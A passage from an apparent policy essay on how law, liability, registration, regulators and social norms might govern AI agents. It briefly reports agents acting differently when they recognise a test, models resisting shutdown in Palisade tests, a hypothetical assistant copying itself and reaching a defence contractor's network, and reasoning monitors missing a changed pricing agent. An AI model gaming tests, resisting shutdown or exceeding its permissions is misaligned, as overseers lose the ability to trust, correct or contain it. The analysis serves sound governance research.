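Inspection could also increase, as it did when Burbank's software replaced neighbours' reports, provided regulators can keep pace. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns against perfect enforcement. If agents caught and punished every small infraction, people could no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it, and might be penalised before they could challenge the law in court.

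### Why ordinary law might fail

Kolt also gives a broader argument for doubting that existing law can control very capable agents. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Agents that act on their own will in practice either obey the law or break it, whatever their legal status.
2. People obey the law because they fear sanctions or because they accept its rules as binding.
3. Sanctions may not deter agents.
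4. Nobody knows how to make agents reliably accept rules as binding.
5. Even agents that obey existing law may produce bad outcomes.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In Kolt's example, a startup founder sends one agent to collect data from websites, another to search patents for ideas and a third to write forecasts for investors. Without further instruction, the agents could breach a website's terms, infringe a patent and mislead the investors.

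Premise 2 is incomplete because design also shapes behaviour. A speed bump slows drivers who neither fear the police nor respect the limit. Kolt's preferred remedy, building agents that comply with the law, also relies partly on design.

Kolt gives three reasons for premise 3. Owners and developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motives may be too unlike a person's for threats to work. Owners' reluctance is a weak reason, since the law also makes companies pay fines they would rather not pay. An agent that nobody can switch off would defeat nearly every remedy, but this worry applies much more to superintelligent agents than to those that book flights.

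Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond in *How to Count AIs* to the doubt that legal penalties can motivate AI agents. They argue that anything that pursues a goal will change its behavior when the law penalizes one way of reaching that goal, whether or not it feels fear. They also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models adjust to legal penalties. However, it is easier for a model to respond to a penalty described in a prompt than to be deterred by a judgment that a court might issue two years later.

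On premise 4, Kolt points out that agents exploit flaws in whatever measure their developers use, and that they often behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer could therefore mistake good test results for real acceptance of the rules, and the difference between the two matters most where nobody is checking what the agent does.

Premise 5 holds up best. Billions of agents might make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which an AI with all the world's financial data and laws is told to maximize profit legally and finds loopholes that people never notice. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, similarly suggest that many agents could learn to get around protections against market manipulation that were designed for human traders.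 Agents in the pricing experiments already did a mild version of this when they overcharged buyers without doing anything that cartel law clearly forbids.

But premise 5 is a criticism of the legal rules themselves. Finding and punishing the right agent would not help if it had done nothing illegal, so legislators would have to write new rules. They have long faced the same problem with companies and governments, and Kolt calls their record mixed.

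### Making the principal pay

The simplest answer is to hold the principal liable, because then nobody has to count the agents or understand them. Similarly, the law often holds employers liable for what their employees do on the job.

Arbel and colleagues think holding an AI agent's principal liable is necessary but not enough. The principal may be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find, and even a rich one may have been unable to prevent the harm. They give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The employee, who is best placed to prevent the killing, would face no penalty. They argue that owners of AI agents will often be as poorly placed as Wal-Mart to prevent harm, because checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating.

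An owner has more control over an AI agent than an employer has over an employee, which weakens the analogy between them. An employee has a private life and motives that the employer cannot rewrite, whereas an agent's owner chooses its model, permissions and budget, and can decide to run fewer agents or none. Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault, gives owners a reason to make these choices carefully even if they could never have foreseen the particular harm. Compulsory insurance could cover owners who can't pay, as it does for drivers, and insurers would presumably charge more for agents with bad records.

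This would also discourage some useful agents, especially in small firms that cannot easily pay a large claim. It would probably need new legislation, because few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, as Hadfield and Koh observed. O'Keefe and colleagues add that victims may struggle to detect a violation or prove what caused their loss. Liability is weakest when the principal is a government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from claims for damages.

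### A register of agents

Anyone who wants to sue the principal behind an AI agent must first identify that principal. Arbel and colleagues show how hard this can be with a hypothetical set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, the main systems all report that they followed instructions, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

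As one remedy, Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every contract-making agent to a person or organisation accountable for all its actions. Arbel and colleagues explain how others could check an agent's registration. A public register would hold a code for each entry, and the agent would sign its transactions with a matching secret key. The other party's software could verify the signature in a fraction of a second, much as browsers already verify the identity of websites. The software could also check the agent's authority, so that an agent with a $10,000 limit could not commit its owner to more. Investigators could obtain the owner's name, but the other party needn't learn it, just as a shop needn't know who holds a credit card.

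A valid signature shows whose key was used, but not whether a thief used it. Records also need protection because agents might erase or falsify them, as Hadfield and Koh warn.

Voluntary registration would leave large gaps. A pedestrian can't check a driverless car's credentials before it hits them. Buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymous sellers, and a business that never checks can later say it didn't know. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, possibly with shared liability for businesses that don't. The checking requirement may be hard to enforce on ordinary websites, where many agents now use pages built for people and a shop may not realise its customer is an agent.

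### Giving agents something to lose

The other route Hadfield and Koh describe is legal personhood, under which an agent could sue and be sued, and would own assets that a court could seize. But a court would have to be able to distinguish one agent from another.

Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, no matter which, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does. To deter Betty's misconduct, a court must punish Betty alone if the twins have separate goals, and both of them if they share one.

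An AI agent may or may not care what happens to its copies. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, but a response to a changed prompt is weak evidence for that.

Their proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, avoids the need to find out. An A-corp is a company that people own and agents run. A managing agent holds the master key and gives limited keys to others, so that one copy can view network settings, for example, while another can spend up to $100. Anything an agent does with these keys counts as the A-corp's act and puts its assets at risk. The managing agent needs those assets, partly to pay for the computing power it runs on, so it has a reason to share control only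 with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share control with the wrong agents lose their money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with assets to lose, however many copies each contains.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, under which owners can normally lose only what they put in. An owner could therefore put $500 into an A-corp, let it cause $50,000 of damage and then start another one. Courts can already make owners pay when they give a company too little capital for its risks, but Arbel and colleagues accept that legislators might have to go further or abolish limited liability for A-corps.

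Another difficulty is that competition eliminates A-corps that lose money, which aren't always the ones that break the law. If the chance of a $20,000 fine is 0.005%, an A-corp that gains $1,000 from a violation comes out $999 ahead on average and would grow faster than an honest rival. Deterring A-corps therefore still requires good detection, although their signed records should help.

The incentive also depends on how far ahead the agent's goals extend. An agent whose only task is to book a flight this afternoon has no use for assets next year, when a court might seize them. Then only the human owner has a reason to care about losing them, and the A-corp works mainly as another form of principal liability.

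### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents in high-stakes roles to refuse to break the law, even on their principals' orders, rather than rely on punishment afterwards. Human agents already have no duty to obey unlawful instructions. The proposal matters most in government, where officials and soldiers can refuse an illegal order but an AI agent built only for loyalty would carry it out. Language models can read laws directly, so programmers don't have to translate them into code, which older proposals assumed would be necessary.

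Building agents to obey the law makes intent less of a problem. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that it retract. Nobody would need to decide whether the knife had a mind. Likewise, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with a law against making them, whether or not it can intend anything.

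If a court had to judge an agent's intent, it could look at the agent's instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning. The reasoning is doubtful evidence, since Riemer and colleagues changed a pricing agent's behaviour and the models that read its reasoning did not detect the change.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing agents before governments deploy them and rejecting those that score too low. They are less sure about requiring approval for agents used by private companies, because this could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. People might also get the right to cancel a bad contract that a lawless agent talked them into.

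Testing is the weak point if agents can, as Kolt fears, recognise a test and hide violations. People can also download some models and remove their safeguards, and even an obedient agent can exploit every loophole it finds.

Strict obedience to the law is not always desirable. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even law-following agents will occasionally need to break a law, as when a driverless car crosses a solid line to avoid a child. Somebody has to decide which laws an agent may break and when.

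AI companies already do some of this in a looser form by instructing their agents to follow the law. Kolt reports that these instructions improve compliance in some cases, but notes that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 did not list obeying the law among its hard constraints. The details of the proposal remain unsettled, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to present a consensus.

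### Two copies and a broken contract

Suppose an agent sells 200 chairs to a hotel for $8,000, paid in advance. It then copies itself to handle more orders, and the copy delivers the same chairs to another buyer. By the time the hotel complains, the person running the agents has deleted both.

If the agents were selling for a known furniture maker, the case is fairly easy. The contract binds the maker, and the hotel doesn't have to prove intent or work out which copy made the mistake. Much the same would be true if two sales clerks had sold the chairs twice and then resigned. The maker could argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but customers can generally rely on the authority a business appears to have given.

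If nobody knows who ran the agents, a register can identify the owner, but the hotel still loses $8,000 if the owner has no money or insurance. An A-corp would outlive both copies, and its signature on the contract would settle who was liable, though the hotel could recover its loss only if the A-corp had assets.

A law-following agent might have broken the contract too. Courts usually let a party break a contract and pay for the loss, so a breach alone is not among the wrongs O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to refuse to commit. But knowingly selling the same chairs twice could be fraud, and an agent built to obey criminal law should refuse to do it.

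Deletion causes the most difficulty in fraud prosecutions, because prosecutors would have to show what the copy knew, and its memory may be gone. If the furniture maker knew nothing about the second sale, the hotel could recover its money even though nobody was guilty of a crime. A court can't punish a deleted agent, and punishing a new copy would deter only agents that care what happens to their copies. Requiring owners to keep their agents' records for as long as anyone can sue would at least preserve the evidence.

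### How far companies are a precedent

Legal responsibility doesn't require a human body, or even a single human mind. The law has held companies responsible for centuries, though lawyers once complained that a company had no soul to damn and no body to kick. A company keeps one registered identity even when its entire staff changes, and it owns assets that a court can take. Courts can hold it liable without knowing which employee was at fault, and they infer what it knew or intended from the circumstances.

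Owners can also use companies to shield assets from legal claims. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Agents could set up such structures much faster, although registration fees and capital requirements would slow them. Companies have used their legal rights to influence the laws that govern them, and Kolt worries that agents with similar rights would do the same.

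Companies differ from AI agents because they act through people. An owner can copy an agent in seconds, but not a company's experienced staff. More importantly, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law controls companies largely by controlling the people who act for them. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties, and some offences disqualify them from serving again. Employees can go to prison, and they can refuse an order or report it. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, still requires directors to be human.

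Company law has depended on being able to punish individuals as well as seize company assets. If AI agents replaced all the staff, the company would still have assets to seize, but it would lose the people who had personal reasons to obey the law. Unless the agents' developers had built them to refuse illegal orders, there might be nobody in the company to refuse them.

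## Whether regulators can understand and keep pace with what they supervise

If AI agents replace the employees who might have refused an illegal order, regulators will have to catch more of the illegal behaviour themselves. Regulators rely mostly on people reading filings, asking questions and holding meetings. This has worked tolerably well because the people they supervise work in the same way and at about the same speed.

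### Rules, powers and detection

People who complain that regulation is slow may mean that new rules take years to pass, that agencies hesitate to use powers they already have, or that nobody notices when a firm breaks a rule. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Britain's experience with "buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers split a purchase into interest-free instalments, shows that regulators can act sooner by using existing law than by waiting for new rules. Rathi (2026), who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that it took about six years to bring this credit under the FCA. Before that process was complete, in February 2022, the FCA used general consumer-contract law to get Klarna and three other lenders to change terms that it thought might be unfair.

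Regulation can also be slow when the powers already exist. Since November 2024, British financial regulators have had rules for overseeing "critical third parties", suppliers such as cloud companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee on 1 April that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

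Regulators also need to be able to detect violations. Fresno had clear watering rules and the power to fine people, but its inspectors punished only 0.4% of violations, and a new law would not have changed that.

If a regulator needs two years to notice a fraud, a month to act and three years to obtain a power it lacks, acting in a week instead of a month barely shortens the total delay. AI tools can help regulators notice problems sooner, but they do much less to speed up a vote in parliament to grant new powers.

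### Why law tends to lag

The usual argument that regulation lags behind technology is that legislators respond to problems they have already seen, and the technology changes while they debate. David Collingridge described a less obvious difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive. Legislating faster would not solve this problem, because legislators would have to write the rules before they knew which harms to prevent.

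Some of the delay also has a purpose. Consultations, votes and appeals give people a chance to correct a bad rule before it binds them.

### Ashby's principle

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control, published a more general reason to expect regulators to struggle. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter.

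Suppose overnight rain raises a canal by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 centimetres, and each morning a lock-keeper opens a sluice to lower it. If the sluice has six settings, one for each possible rise, the keeper can always restore the normal level. With only three settings, which lower the water by 1, 3 or 5 centimetres, the canal ends up either at the normal level or a centimetre above it. With two settings, 1 and 4 centimetres, it can end up at any of three levels. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different outcomes, provided that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

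The argument is that AI agents keep finding new ways to behave, so *D* grows quickly, while *R* grows only when a legislature or agency creates a new power. Regulators would then leave more and more of what agents do uncorrected.

This argument is weakest in its proviso. A weir, a low wall that lets water above a certain height spill over, keeps the canal's level down however much it rains. Spending limits, trading halts and the blunt rules that Brunnermeier recommends to central banks work in the same way. Regulators can also reduce *D*, for instance by allowing agents to use only standard contracts. And they don't have to supply every response themselves, since courts, insurers and firms' own compliance staff supply some.

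In another respect, Ashby's count understates the regulator's difficulty. An agent that profits from a gap in the rules can look for another once a regulator closes it, whereas rain doesn't change when a lock-keeper installs a new sluice.

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a related 1970 paper by Ashby and Roger Conant, shows that the simplest of the best possible controllers responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. A thermostat does this without understanding the weather, so the theorem does not prove that supervisors must understand what they supervise, although the title suggests it does.

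### The EU AI Act against the growth of AI

The European Union's AI Act gives a rough measure of the lag. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024. The proposal centred on rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The rules for systems that assess borrowers are therefore due to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

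METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The earliest figures in the table below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data. The November 2025 figure comes from CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, and the March 2026 figure from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information.

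| Date | The AI Act | Time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 8.9 seconds (davinci-002) |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | 36 seconds (GPT-3.5) |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | 2 hours 42 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
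| March 2026 | The Council agrees its position on the delay | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | The high-risk rules are still a year away | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

The time horizon grew about 16,000-fold, or fourteen doublings, from the first row to the last. The growth can't be measured that precisely. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR changed its set of tasks along the way. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

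The doublings are not equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. About four of the fourteen doublings fall in that range, so those doublings represent little real progress.

The AI Act doesn't regulate the length of tasks. A duty to keep records of loan decisions makes as much sense for a model that works for a week as for one that works for nine seconds. Other duties become harder to meet as tasks get longer. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which is much easier when the system scores one application at a time than when it works unattended for days.

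The growth of AI did not cause most of the delay in applying the European Union's AI Act. The law took three years and three months to get from proposal to entry into force, and its first high-risk rules will apply three years and four months after that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed those rules, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations. Standards for AI may well be slow to write because the technology is new, but governments would have had to set up their supervisory authorities even if AI had stopped improving in 2021.

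European legislators moved quickly on another part of the same regulation, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. A ban needs no technical standards, which may be why it took effect before rules that the Commission had proposed in 2021. Rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT also took effect before them. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, but legislators added some during the negotiations, and these have applied since August 2025.

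Postponing rules can leave people exposed to harm while models keep improving. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person ever knowing. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *T* months, a delay of *L* months lets it grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, put the doubling time at about seven months in 2019 and four in 2024. Over the sixteen-month postponement, task lengths would grow about fivefold at the older rate and sixteenfold at the newer one.

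### Nineteen days in June

The United States government moved much faster in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department already had this power, so Congress didn't have to pass a law. Both models were available again on 1 July.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, states the main criticism in its title. A presidential order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If a company cannot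 safely release a model without the government's approval, it in effect needs a licence, though Congress never passed a law requiring one.

Speed and legitimacy conflict here. The department could act within days partly because few people had to agree, which also meant that few could object. Officials might reply that the system corrected itself, since they lifted the restriction within three weeks. Outsiders will find that hard to assess because, according to a November report in The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

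The case is also a weak guide to how governments would handle millions of agents. Anthropic could withdraw its best models everywhere at once because it runs them on computers it controls, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Breeden estimated that open models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, so withdrawing a closed model may give a government less than a year before an open model matches it.

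### What Breeden thinks the rules missed

British financial rules are mostly technology-agnostic, which means they apply in the same way whatever tools a firm uses. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said these rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

The existing rules for card payments mostly assume that a customer either approved a payment or didn't. A customer who asks an agent to "refill my fridge" has approved a goal, and the agent might make thirty purchases over a month to meet it. The customer has to consent to all of them somehow, and somebody has to bear the loss if the agent buys the wrong things or a thief takes control of it. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability among the biggest open issues.

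In the April letter to parliament, Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and described existing regulation as flexible and effective. In a speech three months later, Breeden asked whether technology-agnostic rules were still sufficient and admitted that the latest AI models had surprised the Bank in the spring. The change is smaller than it looks, because Breeden had also promised in the letter to keep the rules under review. Still, it suggests that a central bank can revise its views on AI in months, although the speech did not change any rules.

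Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop, that is, to have a person approve everything an agent does before it takes effect. Simple arithmetic supports this. A person who takes 30 seconds over each approval can handle 960 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need eleven people to watch it. Most firms would not pay for that, since they use agents to save labour. If they gave the job to one person, that person would have less than three seconds for each action and would probably approve nearly everything.

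The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts among the bankers, technologists and academics who advise the Bank and the FCA. One of their alternatives is to use ordinary software to limit what agents can do. For example, an agent may decide what to buy, but a separate program blocks any payment above £500. People then approve the limits once and review only the exceptions. This protects against a single large harmful action, but not against thousands of small ones that are each within the limit.

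Newspapers gave most attention to the idea of stopping AI trading across a whole market. Breeden raised it more tentatively, as something the Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore. The simulations could also test whether agents can take public policy goals into account when they trade. Unlike a circuit breaker, a stop aimed at faulty AI models would require identifying which orders came from them.

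Breeden thinks supervisors should ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. One reason, according to the consortium's members, is that a small error shared by many firms' models is harder to notice than an outage at a shared AI provider, which can spread within minutes and is obvious to everyone. Each firm's records may look normal, and only someone who compares several firms will see the pattern. A regulator is well placed to make that comparison if it collects the data.

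### What outsiders can learn about a model

Even an assessor with generous access can find it hard to understand what an AI company is doing. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

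That is a wide range for a question about what had already happened inside one company. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine the evidence, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A regulator with legal powers could demand to see everything, so secrecy need not stop it from understanding a model. But confidentiality would still prevent the public from checking the regulator's conclusions, and a company can't give the regulator an interpretation of the model that its own staff don't have.

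### Regulators' own agents

Regulators are starting to use AI themselves. Rathi, who said that legislation "will never keep up", also said the FCA is exploring an AI agent as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where banks and other large institutions trade. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. The agent would help spot possible market abuse, and people would supply the judgement. The FCA also expects to use its powers over whole markets regularly, not only in exceptional cases.

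Staffing is another reason for regulators to use AI. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the FCA is about to take over money-laundering supervision of some 60,000 businesses, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates. In a May speech quoted in CMS's *FCA* (2026), Rathi described partner organisations facing "more complexity, volume and velocity, without more resource". Bank of England supervisors are exploring language models that extract data from documents and answer questions about them.

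These are mostly plans and trials, and neither Rathi nor Breeden gave figures for breaches found or time saved. The best evidence that automated detection works still comes from simpler cases like Burbank's watering rules, where the software only had to compare meter readings with a timetable. Market abuse is harder to detect because it often depends on why somebody traded, which can't be measured directly.

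### Errors the regulator inherits

One objection is that a regulator that relies on AI takes on the AI's mistakes, and that people can't check the results if the regulator needed AI because there was too much data for people to review.

Regulators can supervise more trades than they can review individually, because checking an accusation is usually easier than finding the culprit. Suppose 100 of 10 million trades are abusive, and the regulator's system catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest trades. It will flag 99 abusive trades and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alert in a hundred will be correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which is tedious but possible. Reviewing all 10 million trades at the same pace would take about a thousand people a year.

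Abusive trades that the system misses are harder to deal with. In this example it misses only one, and checking unflagged trades at random would almost never find it. The regulator can plant test cases instead. If it inserts *n* fake abuses and the system finds them all, the share of abuses the system misses, *m*, is probably below 3/*n*, because the chance of finding all *n*, (1−*m*)^*n*, falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. If the system finds all of 300 planted cases, the regulator can be fairly confident that it misses less than 1%. But this holds only for abuses that resemble the planted ones, and clever offenders will use other methods.

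Shared errors make matters worse. Suppose a bank's monitoring system misses 10% of abuses and the regulator's system also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both miss

*m*² + ρ*m*(1−*m*),

which is 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and the full 10% when the systems always fail together. Since Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar trading decisions, a regulator can't count on independence just because it bought the best model available. It may do better to pair that model with cruder tools that fail in other ways.

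Sometimes a regulator can check its own system but doesn't. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. The program, which used no AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records and assumed it had arrived evenly through the year. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits, appeared to have been hiding A$1,000 of income every fortnight. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people, who had to prove they didn't owe it.

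Anyone could have found the error in Robodebt's formula with a pocket calculator, and many people complained, but the scheme ran for about four years. Replacing the formula with an AI model would make such errors harder to find. But the victims mainly needed an official who was willing to listen and had the authority to stop the demands, and the formula's transparency did not give them one.

For now, it seems sensible to let AI find possible breaches and leave decisions about guilt to people. METR's November update supports this approach. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a trader meant to mislead the market is probably more like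 those tasks than like coding. The approach will become harder to maintain if the number of alerts grows much faster than the number of people who can judge them.

### The case that regulators have time

The main reply to the lag argument is that regulators only have to keep up with what firms and households use AI for, which changes more slowly than what AI can do in a laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that use lags invention by decades in safety-critical fields.

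Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a reply to Hadfield and Koh, argues that even an agent that understands its task and does what its owner wants still needs information from colleagues who may prefer to hide it, and permission from customers, suppliers and regulators. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand. To get the most from agents, a company must change its habits and management, and sometimes the law around it must change too.

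Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag their technical capabilities, "perhaps by many years", and compares agents to the engines and electricity of 1885. A farmer could soon imagine driving to market or lighting the kitchen. The bigger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, but a tractor needed suitable ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics. Thirty years later, many farmers still had few of these benefits.

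Finance fits this account so far. Rathi cited studies showing that more than 80% of financial firms were already adopting AI, but Breeden said that trading firms mostly limited autonomous systems to lower-risk work such as research. Laboratory results may also overstate what AI does in ordinary jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The projected task lengths, at 80% reliability, were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

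Bryan's argument is strongest where a company must reorganise to use an agent, and weaker where the agent can use existing connections. Traders' computers were connected to exchanges long before AI agents arrived, and Robinhood could offer agents to millions of customers without any of them having to reorganise. Within three months, shopping agents that click through ordinary web pages came to place most agent orders on Forter's network, and shops didn't have to change anything. An agent capable enough to use tools made for people can avoid many of the obstacles Bryan describes.

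Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on wide adoption. Criminals with a few agents can break into a bank that uses none. Cyberattacks were Breeden's most immediate worry.

Regulators are organisations too, and Bryan's reasoning applies to them at least as well as to carmakers. If a firm takes ten years to reorganise around AI, a public agency with fixed pay scales and procurement rules may take fifteen. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that regulators will use the extra time. Kapoor and colleagues still think institutions need serious reform, and Bryan wants faster changes to the law so that people can benefit from agents sooner. Part of the delay Bryan describes comes from regulators withholding permission. If they started granting it because they believed adoption was slow anyway, that part of the delay would disappear.

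The two sides therefore disagree less about AI than about which organisations will change first. Slow adoption seems a good reason not to rush detailed laws for every kind of agent, but it does little to justify delaying work on detection systems or the designation of critical suppliers, since both take years and would be useful even if agents spread slowly.

### What would show either side wrong

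The slow-adoption view can be tested soon. If agents make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, as the Accenture Song executive expects, adoption in retail will have taken a couple of years rather than decades. Finance would be a more serious test. If agents with broad discretion were placing a large share of stock market orders by the end of 2027, it would be hard to argue that organisations' slowness to change had given regulators much time.

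The lag argument would be much weaker if agents did spread that fast and regulators still kept up, for instance by catching the first serious abuses within days and stopping them under existing powers. It would also be weaker if simple limits on spending and trading kept working through several generations of models, because regulators would then not need a new response for every new behaviour. A late law proves little by itself, as the AI Act's missing standards show.

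Records of real incidents would help settle the dispute more than measures of what models can do, because both sides expect those measures to rise. Members of the Bank of England's consortium have suggested standardised incident reporting. If each report recorded when a problem began, when a regulator noticed it and when it stopped, anyone could see whether regulators were falling behind.

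## Social norms: expectations, reputation and punishment among agents

Regulators never see most of what people do to each other, such as whether they wait their turn, return favours or tell a stranger the truth about a second-hand bike. Social norms govern most of this behaviour, and do so with few resources. They also depend on people more directly than prices or laws do, because a norm consists of little more than what people expect of each other.

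### Norms, habits, conventions and laws

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm because they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it, and that most of them think everyone should. Their own opinion of the norm matters little. Bicchieri notes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that many studies have found no correlation between what people personally think is right and what they do, even when it comes to honesty.

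Norms are easy to confuse with other regular behaviour. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of Bicchieri's book *Norms in the Wild*, gives the example of umbrellas, which people use in the rain whatever their neighbours do, so using them is only a shared habit. Conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, differ from norms because nobody gains by breaking them. Sweden switched smoothly from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left when everyone else was moving to the right.

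Following a norm means giving something up. Someone who jumps a queue gets served sooner, so the others need a way to make queue-jumping unpleasant. Laws also deter people this way, but a state writes them down and sets the penalties in advance, while people enforce norms by gossiping about offenders, ridiculing them or ignoring them.

Suppose two farmers share a well in a dry month. If both hold back, each grows a crop worth 3, and if both pump freely, each gets 2. A farmer who pumps while the other holds back gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each farmer gets more by pumping, whatever the other does, so both pump and get 2 instead of 3.

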